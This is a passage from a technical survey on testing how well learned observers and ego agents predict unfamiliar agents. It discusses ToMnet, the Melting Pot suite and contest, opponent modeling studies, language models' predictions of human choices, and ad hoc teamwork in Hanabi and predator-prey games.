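| Both, character embeddings shuffled | 1.57 | 1.69 |
| Both, mental state embeddings shuffled | 1.16 | 1.20 |

The full network predicted new agents almost as well as known ones. Its loss of 0.73 means it typically gave a probability of 48% to the action the agent took, compared with 33% for the version that saw only the maze. Removing the character net increased the gap in loss between known and new agents from 0.01 to 0.15. Without that net, the network may have learned to recognize individual training agents from their quirks in the current episode, which would not help with new agents, but the experiment didn't test this.

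Shuffling the character embeddings raised the loss on test agents to 1.69, which is worse than guessing. So the predictions depended on the embedding, and the wrong agent's embedding misled the network badly. How much the embedding captured about individuals is less clear. Only one agent in twelve shares both species and favourite object with a given agent, so a random swap nearly always changes at least one of the two. A stricter control would shuffle only among agents that share both. If the loss hardly changed, the embedding would be little more than a label for species and favourite object.

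The gap of 0.01 is also an imprecise measure of how much accuracy ToMnet loses on unfamiliar agents. On its other two outputs, ToMnet did slightly better on the test agents than on the training agents: 0.14 compared with 0.16 for which objects the agent would consume, and 2.04 compared with 2.16 for which squares it would occupy. ToMnet had not trained on the test agents, so they were probably a little easier to predict. This could have hidden a real loss of accuracy in predicting actions.

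Even if the result holds, it shows generalization only to new random seeds, because the two groups of networks differed in nothing else.

The number of agents needs care as well. The 120 test agents came from 30 trained networks, each with four colour versions. A network that follows the left-hand wall does so in all four, so the versions provide little independent evidence. Extra episodes from the same network add even less. If there are $G$ independently trained networks with $m$ episodes each, the standard error of the average loss is

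$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{G\,m}}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the spread between networks and $\sigma_w$ the spread between episodes of one network. Take made-up values of 0.2 and 1, with 30 networks and 1,000 episodes each. The standard error is 0.037, and no number of further episodes would bring it below 0.036. Someone who treated the 30,000 episodes as independent would report 0.006. For a claim about new species, the species is the unit, and this experiment had three, all of them in training.

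A builder should publish the loss for each agent as well as the average. An average loss of 0.73 can occur when the observer predicts every network about equally well, but also when it fails completely on a few.

### Melting Pot

Testing an ego agent takes more work, because the other agents have to be present and able to react. Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, reduces this work by using trained agents as the other agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite with over 80 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 games.

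Melting Pot separates a game's physical world, the substrate, from its players. Developers may train a population of agents, called focal agents, on the substrate by any method and for as long as they like. The test puts some of them into the same substrate with a background population of agents they have never met. This combination of substrate and background population is called a scenario, and developers may not train on it. The main score is the average reward per focal agent.

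In "visitor" scenarios, the background agents are the majority. One uses a sixteen-player game in which berries ripen faster the more bushes share a colour. Four focal agents who earn most from red berries join twelve background agents who all plant green, and the focal agents do best if they notice this and plant green too. In "resident" scenarios, the focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. Because the substrate stays the same, an unfamiliar map is unlikely to explain a bad score.

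The designers picked the green-planting agents from a larger set of trained agents because they tended more strongly to plant green. They built many other background agents by rewarding them for a chosen behaviour. For more complex behaviour, they trained several simple skills and linked them with a short script. One such agent cleans a polluted river only while others are cleaning. These methods give the designers good control over what is unfamiliar about an agent, but most of the background agents are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and none are people.

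The berry game also shows how the choice of test agents can favour one method. Its background agents were trained with an algorithm called ACB, which was also one of the methods under test and had the highest average score in the 2022 results. Focal agents trained with ACB had practised only with other ACB agents, so the background agents may have been more familiar to them than to focal agents trained with other methods. Agapiou and colleagues attribute ACB's lead mainly to a layer that rescales rewards, which ACB lacked in 2021, and that may well be the larger factor. Testing with background agents trained with several algorithms would separate the two explanations.

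Rewards from different games are not comparable, so the suite rescales them. A score of 0 usually corresponds to an agent that acts at random, and 1 to an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario. In eleven scenarios, however, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. In one cooking scenario, the random agent, which makes no predictions, scored higher than any trained agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks, while the trained agents interfered with them. In a coin-collecting game, the random agent did so badly that every method appeared successful after rescaling, though none had learned to cooperate.

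A public contest in 2023, described in *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), ranked entries by such a score and drew over 600 participants. The organizers chose four substrates and published 22 scenarios for development. They ranked the finalists on 51 held-out scenarios, with 80 episodes per entry. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best published baseline.

The winning entry was a set of hand-written rules for each substrate, including rules for telling focal agents from background agents. Its developers refined the rules by watching where the entry lost points. The highest-scoring teams often left the background agents badly off. In one video, two focal agents eliminate the only background agent and then share its territory. The top two teams also ranked high because of their scores on a few substrates, and did poorly on the others.

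Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the held-out scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had intended. Also, for ten days before the final, teams could submit entries to 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios, see their scores and make changes. The final ranking used all 51, so teams had already used nearly a quarter of the test during development, although they never saw the code of the background agents in those scenarios.

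Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the entries. They labelled each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it requires and fitted a Bayesian model that estimates each entry's separate abilities from its scores. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperation, and some lower-ranked entries were better cooperators. The labels make this kind of analysis possible, and a builder can write them before the test with little effort.

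Several of the organizers later worked on a contest for language-model agents at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), the contest kept the division into public scenarios for development and held-out scenarios for evaluation. Researchers also still use Melting Pot. For example, *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes an experiment on four of its environments. But a result on Melting Pot doesn't always involve unfamiliar agents, so a reader has to check whether a paper used the test scenarios or only the original games. *CoDreamer* (2024), which is about communication between cooperating agents, uses only the original games.

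### Seen and unseen opponents in two studies from 2026

A more direct design tests the same ego agent against the opponents it trained with and against a separate set. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) compared five ego agents this way. Four learn an embedding of the opponent by predicting something about the episode, such as the opponent's next action or a future state of the game. The fifth has no opponent model. The paper's own method, MIX, learns four embeddings and weights them according to what helps it earn reward.

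In a predator-prey game and a food-gathering game, all five methods generally earned less against unseen opponents. MIX still matched or beat the others in most settings. Every method trained against the same opponents, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

Returns fell even though the unseen opponents were only mildly unfamiliar. In both games, the same algorithm produced the training and test opponents, with the same setting for how diverse they should be, so the test opponents were new draws from the same process.

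The third game, a poker variant with three cards, shows more exactly how close the training and test opponents can be. The second player's strategy consists of two probabilities: how often to bluff with the lowest card and how often to call a bet with the middle one. All pairs of these probabilities form a square, which divides into six regions. Within each region, the same counter-strategy is the best response to every opponent. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues drew one unseen opponent from each region. They also had six training opponents, and if those cover the regions too, the ego agent only has to recognize an unseen opponent's region and needs no new counter-strategy. Leaving one whole region out of training would make the test harder without adding work.

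Returns alone can't show whether an agent predicted its opponent badly or responded badly, so the researchers also trained a linear classifier to identify the opponent from the embedding. As a control, they trained the same classifier on the output of a network with random weights, since even an untrained network's output can contain some information about the opponent. The learned embeddings did better than this control in all three games. But the classifier only had to choose among opponents from training, so its accuracy is not evidence about unfamiliar opponents. In the poker game, one could instead train it to estimate the opponent's two probabilities and test it on pairs of probabilities held out of training.

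*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger drop in a different kind of system. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that plays capture the flag with three boats on each side, and a simulator selects the better versions by playing them against a pool of opponents. The final programs then play 20 games against each of ten opponents, five from the original pool and five held out. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs, all with the same language model. OpenEvolve's rate on seen opponents is calculated from its overall rate of 0.500.

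| System | Seen opponents | Unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.780 | 0.342 |
| FAMOU | 0.743 | 0.617 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.688 | 0.312 |

ShinkaEvolve would have won a comparison on seen opponents alone. Much of its drop against the held-out opponents probably comes from fitting its programs to the pool of seen opponents, because FAMOU, the researchers' own system, faced the same ten held-out opponents and dropped far less. Part of each system's drop may have nothing to do with unfamiliarity, since the held-out opponents may be stronger players. FAMOU adds its own best programs to the pool as it runs and gives extra weight to whichever opponent it does worst against.

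The seen opponents were unusually familiar here, because four of the five appear to be the hand-written programs from which the evolution started. The unseen ones were also hand-written, and at least one assigns roles by auction, as one of the seen opponents does. Five held-out opponents of this kind are too few to predict the result against a sixth with a different design. Even the ranking depends on which opponents are used, since OpenEvolve's programs scored lower than ShinkaEvolve's against the ten opponents but beat them in direct matches.

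Li and colleagues also warn about short tests. Scores from three games per opponent had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games. This is unsurprising because the standard error of a win rate near one half is 0.29 after three games and 0.11 after twenty. Playing more games reduces this noise but does not make up for having few opponents.

The study shows how large the gap between performance against seen and unseen agents can become when developers select programs using a fixed set of agents. It doesn't show how well the programs predicted other agents, because the researchers measured only how they played, and none of them needs a model of its opponent to play.

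### Recorded behaviour and live interaction

In an open-loop test, the observer's predictions have no effect on the agent it watches. In a closed-loop test, an ego agent acts on the predictions, and the other agent responds to those actions. ToMnet's tests were open-loop, which was enough because each agent was alone in its maze and had no ego agent to respond to.

In traffic, however, splitting the data by driver can miss errors, because all the drivers may have been reacting to the same car. Suppose the car that records the data always brakes when another driver wants to merge. The other drivers then almost always go first, and an observer trained on the recordings will learn to predict this. It will score well on held-out drivers too, since they also met a car that braked. But if a planner uses the observer in a car that doesn't brake, some of the drivers predicted to go first will wait,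 and others may not see in time that they should.

Leibo and colleagues point out that changing one agent's policy changes the environment of every agent that depends on it. They see this as useful because each new background population creates a new test. The same dependence also means that an open-loop score holds only for ego agents that behave like the one in the recordings. This limitation underlies the interaction distribution shift and the feedback loop described in the first section.

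A closed-loop test avoids the problem but usually produces only a return, which is as ambiguous as it was for the random cook. The builder can get both kinds of evidence from the same runs by saving the observer's prediction before each move and scoring it afterwards with log loss. If predictions are good but returns are poor, the planner needs improvement. If returns are good but predictions are poor, the task probably doesn't require much prediction, and the builder will need a harder one to judge the observer.

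Two observers steer their ego agents differently, so their live runs produce different interactions, and one set may be easier to predict. Testing both observers on the same set of live interactions makes their losses comparable. The separate live runs show what happens when each observer is used in practice.

Closed-loop tests on people are slow and sometimes dangerous, so builders often test with simulated people first. The results are only as reliable as the simulated reactions, which usually come from another learned model with its own training population. A small live trial is still worth running, even with too few participants to rank methods, because it can expose reactions that the simulator never produces.

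### Checklist

1. Write down how the agents in use will differ from the training agents, and whether the situation will differ too.
2. Split by training run, person or species, never by episode. Keep copies and saved versions of an agent together.
3. Include at least one split harder than new random seeds. If the model will meet people, include people.
4. For each simulated test agent, report how well the most similar training agent predicts it, and mark the near-duplicates.
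5. Find out how the test agents were made. If one competitor's training partners came from the same algorithm, add test agents from another source.
6. Score every method after the same numbers of observations, starting from zero.
7. Compare the loss with uniform guessing, with an observer that sees no history, and with embeddings shuffled among agents of the same species.
8. For an ego agent, report prediction loss, its own return and the other agents' returns separately.
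9. Give results for each agent, and calculate error bars from the number of independent agents.
10. If the other agents can react, test in live interaction as well as on recordings.
11. Keep the final test agents out of every earlier decision, including practice rounds.

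## Predicting agents with new goals or different abilities

An agent's goals can be new to an observer because the agent weighs familiar goals in proportions that no training agent had, or because it wants something that no training agent wanted. In ToMnet's mazes, where each agent has its own rewards for four coloured objects, an agent that values the pink and orange objects equally has a new mix of familiar goals. Such agents are rare, because under the distribution that Rabinowitz and colleagues used, about 94% of agents have one object worth at least nine tenths of their total reward. But the observer has watched many agents walk to pink and many walk to orange, so it has relevant examples for predicting an agent that takes whichever is nearer.

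An agent whose goal is to stand in a particular corner is harder to predict, because no training agent had a corner as its goal. Suppose the observer has learned a fixed list of four goals, one for each object, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which one the agent has. It can only rank the goals on the list, so it has to attribute one of them to the agent. Suppose also that the corner is just behind the orange object, and that the observer assigns probability 0.9 to a step towards the agent's goal and 0.1 to a step away from it. After eight steps towards the corner, four of which also lead towards the pink object, orange is $9^4 = 6{,}561$ times as likely as pink. If the other two objects fit no better than pink, the observer assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to orange being the goal. In the next maze, the orange object is somewhere else, and the observer wrongly predicts with high confidence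 that the agent will walk towards it.

A network doesn't have to learn such a list. ToMnet also predicts which squares an agent will occupy, and that output could represent a walk to the corner. But ToMnet was trained on agents that were heading for objects, so its training did little to teach it to predict such a walk.

### One walk, two explanations

Even known goals are ambiguous if agents differ in how much they will pay to reach them. Take the ToMnet population in which a fifth of the agents were hurried, losing 0.5 per move, and the rest were patient. Suppose an agent walks to a green object, the nearest one. A hurried agent would do this whatever its tastes, while a patient agent would do it only if green were its favourite, which has a probability of about one in four. The posterior probability that the agent is hurried is

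$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.25} = 0.5$$

If the nearest object in the next maze is blue, an ideal observer considers blue and green equally likely. A long walk to orange, by contrast, rules out the hurried agents, because the penalty for two moves equals the largest reward any object could give them. This is why ToMnet's predictions of an agent's favourite colour were uncertain after a short walk and confident after a long one.

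The 50% depends on what share of the training agents were hurried. If 5% had been hurried instead of 20%, it would be 17%, and the observer would mostly predict green. An observer trained on patient agents and used on hurried ones will therefore infer a preference when the agent only chose the nearest object. Seeing the agent walk to green again doesn't help if green is still the nearest object, since both kinds of agent would do that.

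### Predicting an opponent's destination

An observer doesn't need a list of possible goals if it predicts where an agent is going. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) trained an observer to output a heatmap of the probability that each square of an 11-by-11 grid is the opponent's destination. The heatmap helps an ego agent compete for food worth one point per piece. Some games have thick fog, which hides everything more than two squares away, and others have thin fog, which hides everything more than five squares away. The observer is a transformer that reads up to 50 of the ego agent's past observations and the changes between consecutive ones.

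The observer needs correct destinations to learn from, but nobody records them during play, so the researchers label each game after it ends. Working backwards from the last step, they label each step with the square where the opponent next ate. If the opponent didn't eat again, they use the square where it stopped. They also blur the labels so that a near miss is penalized less than a distant one. Labelling uses the true state of the game, including what the fog hid, but the observer doesn't need that information during play.

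The ego agent's network receives the heatmap as an extra layer added to its map of walls and food. In preliminary runs where both networks started from scratch, the early heatmaps were noise, and the ego agent's network learned to ignore them permanently. Petran and Edelkamp therefore pre-trained the observer on games between two kinds of hand-written forager. The greedy forager goes for the nearest food it believes is there and gives up if the ego agent seems closer. The simple forager picks a piece at random and pursues it until an agent has eaten it.

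The ego agent then trained against the greedy forager alone. In testing, it also faced the simple forager and a tracker, which sees through the fog, races to the food nearest the ego agent and waits there to block it. The table shows how much more food the ego agent collected per game than a similar agent without the heatmap, on a map with seven scattered pieces of food. The figures average three training runs in a setting where both agents trained well.

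| Opponent | In the observer's training | In the ego agent's training | Thick fog | Thick fog, heatmap blanked | Thin fog | Thin fog, heatmap blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager | Yes | Yes | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Simple forager | Yes | No | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | No | No | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The advantage of 0.31 to 0.52 against the simple forager shows that an ego agent can use goal predictions against an opponent it hasn't practised with. It is not evidence that the observer can predict an unfamiliar agent. As Petran and Edelkamp point out, the forager was new only to the ego agent, because the observer had encountered it in pre-training. Its goals weren't new either, since both foragers seek the same seven pieces of food, which lie in the same places every game. The thick-fog figure is also uncertain, because the standard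 deviation over the three runs was 0.31, as large as the average.

The tracker was new to both networks, and the advantage disappeared against it. Petran and Edelkamp attribute this to a difference in what the ego agent can learn from each opponent's path. A forager's path reveals facts about its destination that the ego agent lacks, while the tracker's destination depends on where the ego agent is going, which the ego agent already knows. This is plausible, but the observer had never trained on such an opponent, so its heatmaps may have been bad. Scoring the heatmaps against the squares the tracker went to would help separate the two explanations, as would adding the tracker to the pre-training games.

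When the researchers replaced the heatmap with zeros during play, the advantage vanished in five of the six cases, so the trained agents evidently relied on the heatmap. The size of the drop probably overstates how much the predictions helped, though, because a real heatmap always adds up to 1 and the ego agent's network had never seen a blank one. Substituting a heatmap from another game would have been a fairer test. The comparison agent also had no access to the 50 past observations that the heatmap summarizes, so part of the advantage may come from a longer memory rather than from inferring goals.

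The advantage over the agent without the heatmap was larger in a setting where that agent trained unreliably. Against the simple forager, it was 0.66 in thick fog and 1.16 in thin fog, leaving out one failed run. But most of this advantage remained after blanking (0.42 and 0.92), so the observer had mainly helped the ego agent to train in this setting. On a denser map, the advantage was at most 0.23 wherever the comparison agent trained well, since losing a race for one piece of food matters little when another is close by.

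### Mistaking weakness for preference

Differences in ability can cause an observer to infer the wrong goal. Suppose a maze has an orange object twelve moves away and a green one three moves away, and each move reduces the reward by 0.01. Agent A values orange at 1 and green at 0.3, but plans only five moves ahead, so it never considers the orange object and walks to the green one for a net reward of 0.27. Agent B values green at 1 and orange at 0.3, plans perfectly, and takes the same three steps. An observer trained only on perfect planners will conclude that both agents prefer green. If orange is three moves away in the next maze and green is four, B will go to green again, but A will go to orange.

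The obvious remedy is to include weak planners in training, and even a few help. Suppose that half the training agents prefer each object and that 10% of them plan only five moves ahead. After A walks to green in the first maze, an ideal observer gives a 9% probability that A is a short-sighted agent that prefers orange. When A then goes to orange in the second maze, the observer's loss is 2.4 nats. That error is large, but the second walk also identifies A as short-sighted and preferring orange, because no other kind of agent in this population would make both walks. For the same reason, some training populations include saved versions of agents at various skill levels.

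More observation helps only if it includes situations where skill and preference lead to different actions. If A's favourite object is always far away and a green one is always near, A will seem to prefer green in every maze. A test of the observer therefore needs some mazes where the green object is farther away than A's favourite.

### Whether language models expect too much of people

An observer that overestimates skill in general will make this mistake with every agent. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models predict a person's choices between gambles, using 9,831 problems that had each been answered by at least 15 people. A typical problem might offer 5 dollars for certain or a 50% chance of 12 dollars. The risky option has an expected value (its average payoff, weighted by probability)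 of 6 dollars, so someone who maximizes expected value would take it.

When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before it answered, its predictions of people's choices matched the expected-value rule much more closely than they matched the actual choices (correlations of 0.94 and 0.61). The actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions matched both less well (0.28 for the rule and 0.48 for the choices). An analysis of GPT-4-Turbo's answers without reasoning suggests that it sometimes ignored the probabilities. Oddly, when the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its answers came closer to what people do.

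For GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64 but also raised the mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. The error probably rose because the predictions made with reasoning were all or nothing, an overconfidence that the correlation alone doesn't reveal. If 60% of people take a gamble, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.16, while a prediction of 50% has a squared error of 0.01.

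People may not notice the models' error, because they tend to make it too. In another test, the models inferred a person's preferences from which set of objects the person chose. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences from the same choices. Asking people whether a model's predictions look sensible is therefore a poor way to check them.

People don't always assume that others reason deeply, though. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) compares people's judgements of how much fun an unfamiliar game would be with those of a program that simulates a few rounds of play. The match was better when the simulated players looked only one move ahead than when they planned further. This is a reason to doubt that a deep planner is the right default for predicting beginners, although the evidence is about how people imagine a game, not how they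 play it.

HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes a later test with a number-guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and the others pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason this far guesses 22, and perfectly rational players who expect the same of each other all guess 0. ChatGPT and Claude overestimated how far their human opponents would reason, both with first-year students and with experienced scientists, and often lost as a result. The models in the study included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. A player who can predict the average can work out a good guess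 almost directly, so a bad result mostly reflects bad prediction.

In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, Lu (2025) found that language models playing the same game against one another reasoned no more than about one step ahead, less than people had in earlier experiments. The models may have expected less of their opponents, or they may have been weaker reasoners.

*SimBench* (2025), a broader comparison, measures how well models reproduce the spread of human answers in 20 datasets, including the one with the gambles. The five best models did worse on behavioural choices, such as gambles and moral dilemmas, than on opinion surveys. This shows that the weakness persists in newer models than those Liu and colleagues tested, but not that the newer models still predict people will choose more rationally than they do.

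More recent work has mostly examined what models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that switching on a model's reasoning made its own gambles follow expected value more sharply. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that newer models act on expected value more consistently than older ones. Most of the older models calculated it correctly but then gave more weight to the details of the scenario. But the trend isn't uniform. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that answers to questions about preferences became more human-like as models advanced, while large, advanced models often answered questions about beliefs rationally.

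If a model predicts people by generating the choice it would make in their place, more rational models will be worse at it. Something like this may have happened in Liu and colleagues' study, where GPT-4o's own choices followed expected value about as closely as its predictions of people did (0.90 and 0.94). But a model that chooses rationally can still learn to predict people who don't. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which Binz and Schulz fine-tuned a language model on the same dataset, and it predicted people about as well as simple models designed for the purpose. A builder using a current model to predict people should test it on recorded human choices before trusting either result.

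### What an agent can see

Agents can also differ in how far they see, which affects their behavior only in some situations. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained one ToMnet on agents with different fields of view, from blind agents to agents that saw the 9-by-9 area around them. ToMnet saw the whole maze and had to infer from past episodes how much each agent could see. When tested on the mazes where objects could swap places, it correctly predicted that agents with wider views would react to more distant swaps.

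Its embeddings clearly separated blind agents from those that saw a 3-by-3 area, but hardly separated agents with 7-by-7 and 9-by-9 views. The 9-by-9 view adds only a ring of 32 squares, so the agents have no reason to behave differently until something important happens in that ring. Most of the time, confusing the two hardly worsens an observer's predictions.

ToMnet also learned only an approximate limit to how far agents see. Even when it had trained only on agents with a 5-by-5 view, which can't see more than two squares in any direction, it predicted some reaction to swaps farther off. Uncertainty about the field of view can't explain this, because every training agent had the same one.

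In another experiment, ToMnet predicted where each agent believed the objects were. The researchers had trained the agents to report their beliefs and used those reports as labels for ToMnet. Such labels from people are scarce and less reliable.

Every field of view in these tests also occurred in training. Researchers could test ToMnet on an unfamiliar field of view by leaving the 5-by-5 agents out of training, then checking whether it predicts that their reactions fall between those of the 3-by-3 and 7-by-7 agents. An agent that sees only what is in front of it would be a harder test, since no square window produces the same behaviour.

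### How much a difference in ability can cost

Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, derive limits on how much a team can lose when its members' abilities change. They describe each agent $i$ by a capability vector $c_i$, a list of $d$ numbers that add up to 1, and assume that rewards and the effects of actions depend linearly on these numbers. Suppose a team follows the policy that is best for another team, whose capabilities are $c'_i$. Compared with its own best policy, it loses at most

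$$\frac{2\,(s_{\max} + \gamma\, d\, V_{\text{mid}})}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}\; D, \qquad D = \max_k \Big|\sum_i a_i\,(c_{ik} - c'_{ik})\Big|$$

The weight $a_i$ is agent $i$'s influence on the game, which is the same in both teams here. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, $s_{\max}$ measures the largest rewards available in one step, and $V_{\text{mid}}$ is half the highest value that the other team can achieve. $D$ measures the difference between the teams by adding up differences across agents, so a slower teammate and a faster one can cancel out. A similar limit applies when agents misjudge each other's capabilities. If every estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$, then $\varepsilon$ replaces $D$.

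The formula shows why small differences in ability should do little harm, but it is too loose to guarantee that a real system will perform well. If we ignore $s_{\max}$, the possible loss as a share of the other team's best value is $dD/(1-\gamma)$. With three capabilities and $\gamma = 0.99$, this reaches 100% when $D$ is only 0.0033. In an experiment on gathering fruit, Mahajan and colleagues found that the limit was close to the actual loss. The capabilities in that experiment were how much each agent valued each fruit, so they probably affected only the rewards, in which case the large term with $V_{\text{mid}}$ would drop out. The limit covers only the team's reward, so an observer's prediction error could be large even when the team loses little.

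Their other experiments show that knowing an agent's abilities doesn't always help. In one, four predators hunted prey on a grid and could bring down a prey animal only if the attackers' combined damage was high enough. When the test teams were new combinations of familiar predators, agents that received everyone's damage values did better than agents that didn't. When the teams also included predators with unfamiliar damage values, the same information made results slightly worse, probably because the agents had not learned what the new values meant. In StarCraft II, a war game with many types of unit, information about abilities helped more when it was a number on a scale, such as accuracy, than when it was a label for the type of unit. This makes sense because a network can interpolate between numbers but not labels.

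### A weaker opponent on a new map

A test on full games of StarCraft II had mixed results. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model, StarWM, to predict what a player will see five seconds later, given the current view and the player's planned actions. Its training games were played on one map against the game's built-in opponent at difficulty levels 6 and 7. The researchers then tested it, without further training, on five games against a level 5 opponent on a new map.

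The table shows the errors in predicted positions. Each error measures how far the predicted units and buildings are from the real ones, with a penalty for any that are missing or invented. "Copying" means predicting that nothing will change.

| Whose units and buildings | Method | Held-out games, familiar map and levels | New map, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own | StarWM | 3.46 | 2.55 |
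| The player's own | Copying | 8.37 | 5.29 |
| The enemy's | StarWM | 18.09 | 22.02 |
| The enemy's | Copying | 16.13 | 18.23 |

In the new games, StarWM still predicted the player's economy, construction and units much more accurately than copying did. The main exception was enemy positions, which it already predicted worse than copying under familiar conditions. The change of map and opponent may have widened that gap, since StarWM's error went from 12% above copying's to 21% above. The map and the opponent changed together, so either could be responsible, and there were only five games.

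Scoring StarWM's predictions in games against the level 5 opponent on the old map would isolate the effect of the opponent and show whether a weaker one is harder to predict. The researchers played such games, but used them to measure how often an agent that used StarWM won. With the larger of two language models choosing the actions, the win rate rose from 20% to 50% over 20 games.

Enemy positions are hard to predict partly because fog hides most enemies. In one game, the player's army moved into an unseen area near an enemy base, and StarWM predicted defenders there. That was a reasonable guess, but it counted as an error because none appeared. Copying avoids such errors because it adds no enemies that weren't in the previous view. Giving a version of StarWM two earlier observations as well as the current one reduced its error in enemy positions only from 18.09 to 17.87, still worse than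 copying. StarWM did predict the health of visible enemies better than copying, even in the new games, where its average error was 11.9 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for copying. It seems to have learned how fighting affects enemy units better than where the enemy will send them.

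## Predicting agents that learn, or that were trained by another method

An agent can have familiar goals and abilities and still be hard to predict because of how it learned. It may have finished learning but keep habits from a training algorithm that produced none of the observer's training agents. Or it may still be learning, so that its behaviour in round 50 depends on what happened in the first 49. To predict an agent that is still learning, the observer has to infer an update rule, meaning how the agent changes its behaviour in response to events, rather than the fixed policy of an agent that has stopped learning.

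### Fixed agents from another training algorithm

Much of the evidence on fixed agents comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. One team might treat a hint about a card as a signal to play it, and another as a signal to keep it. Either convention works if the whole team follows it. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) therefore proposed scoring a player with held-out teammates as well as with copies of itself. The best programs average about 24.6 out of 25 points when playing with copies of themselves, according to *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025).

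In *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023), Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues paired agents trained by different algorithms. Off-belief learning, one of these algorithms, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed random policy had made them, which keeps it from relying on arbitrary conventions. These agents scored well with independently trained agents of the same kind but poorly with agents trained by two older algorithms, independent Q-learning and value decomposition networks (VDN), probably because those agents' hints relied on conventions that off-belief agents ignore.

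The researchers then let each agent continue training with its new partner, whose policy stayed fixed. They measured the cost of adapting with a quantity called adaptation regret:

$$R_T(i,j) = T\,C_j^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{ij}^t\right]$$

$C_{ij}^t$ is the score of learner $i$ with partner $j$ in game $t$, and $C_j^*$ is the best possible score, here 25. Adapting to a partner trained by another algorithm took millions of games. With the most varied set of partners, the Q-learning agent was ahead after 20,000 steps, and the off-belief agent was ahead only after 200,000. Playing well with unfamiliar partners from the start therefore did not make an agent adapt quickly.

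These agents adapted by changing their weights, and their earlier training had not rewarded fast adaptation. The result therefore doesn't show how well an observer could predict the same partners from a few recorded games. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* comes closer to that problem. Developers get limited data, and the test partners are programs that stand in for human players and don't change during the test.

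*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) measured how much conventions differ between five algorithms. In one of its games, three predators chase a prey and score when at least two touch it at the same time. The table shows the average return of mixed teams, with teams whose members trained together on the diagonal.

| | VDN | QMIX | IQL | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
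| VDN | 14.3 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| QMIX | 8.7 | 23.3 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| IQL (independent Q-learning) | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| IPPO | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 8.8 |
| MAPPO | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 10.6 |

VDN and QMIX learn how valuable each action is to the team, while IPPO and MAPPO adjust the policy directly. Teams that combined agents trained by two algorithms of the same kind had a return of almost 9, while teams that combined the two kinds had a return of less than 3. IQL agents did badly even with their own teammates, so their low scores are weak evidence about conventions. The effect of mixing depends on the task. In a StarCraft II battle between ten allied marines and eleven enemies, mixed teams scored 16.2 to 19.0, and teams that had trained together scored 18.9 to 19.9.

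The researchers' ego agent, POAM, uses a network to turn its observations and actions into an embedding of its teammates. The embedding is trained to predict what the teammates currently see and do. In the main test with unfamiliar teammates, the teammates were trained with the same five algorithms but new random seeds. POAM's returns fell, but in three of five tasks it did significantly better than a similar agent without the embedding.

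A further test held out whole algorithms: POAM trained with MAPPO, QMIX and IQL teammates, then played with IPPO and VDN teammates. It again generally did better than the agent without the embedding. This is better evidence, but the cross-play table suggests a weakness in the split, since IPPO is closely related to MAPPO and VDN to QMIX. Training only with VDN, QMIX and IQL teammates and testing with IPPO and MAPPO would be a harder test.

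Wang and colleagues tested POAM's predictions of its teammates' actions only with teammates from training. The predictions improved over the course of an episode. They were more accurate for the fixed teammates than for POAM's own copies, whose policies kept changing during training.

### Why the order of events matters

An agent that learns has an internal state $z_t$, such as its current estimate of how often an opponent plays left. The update rule $F$ changes this state after each round, and a second function $G$ turns the state into action probabilities:

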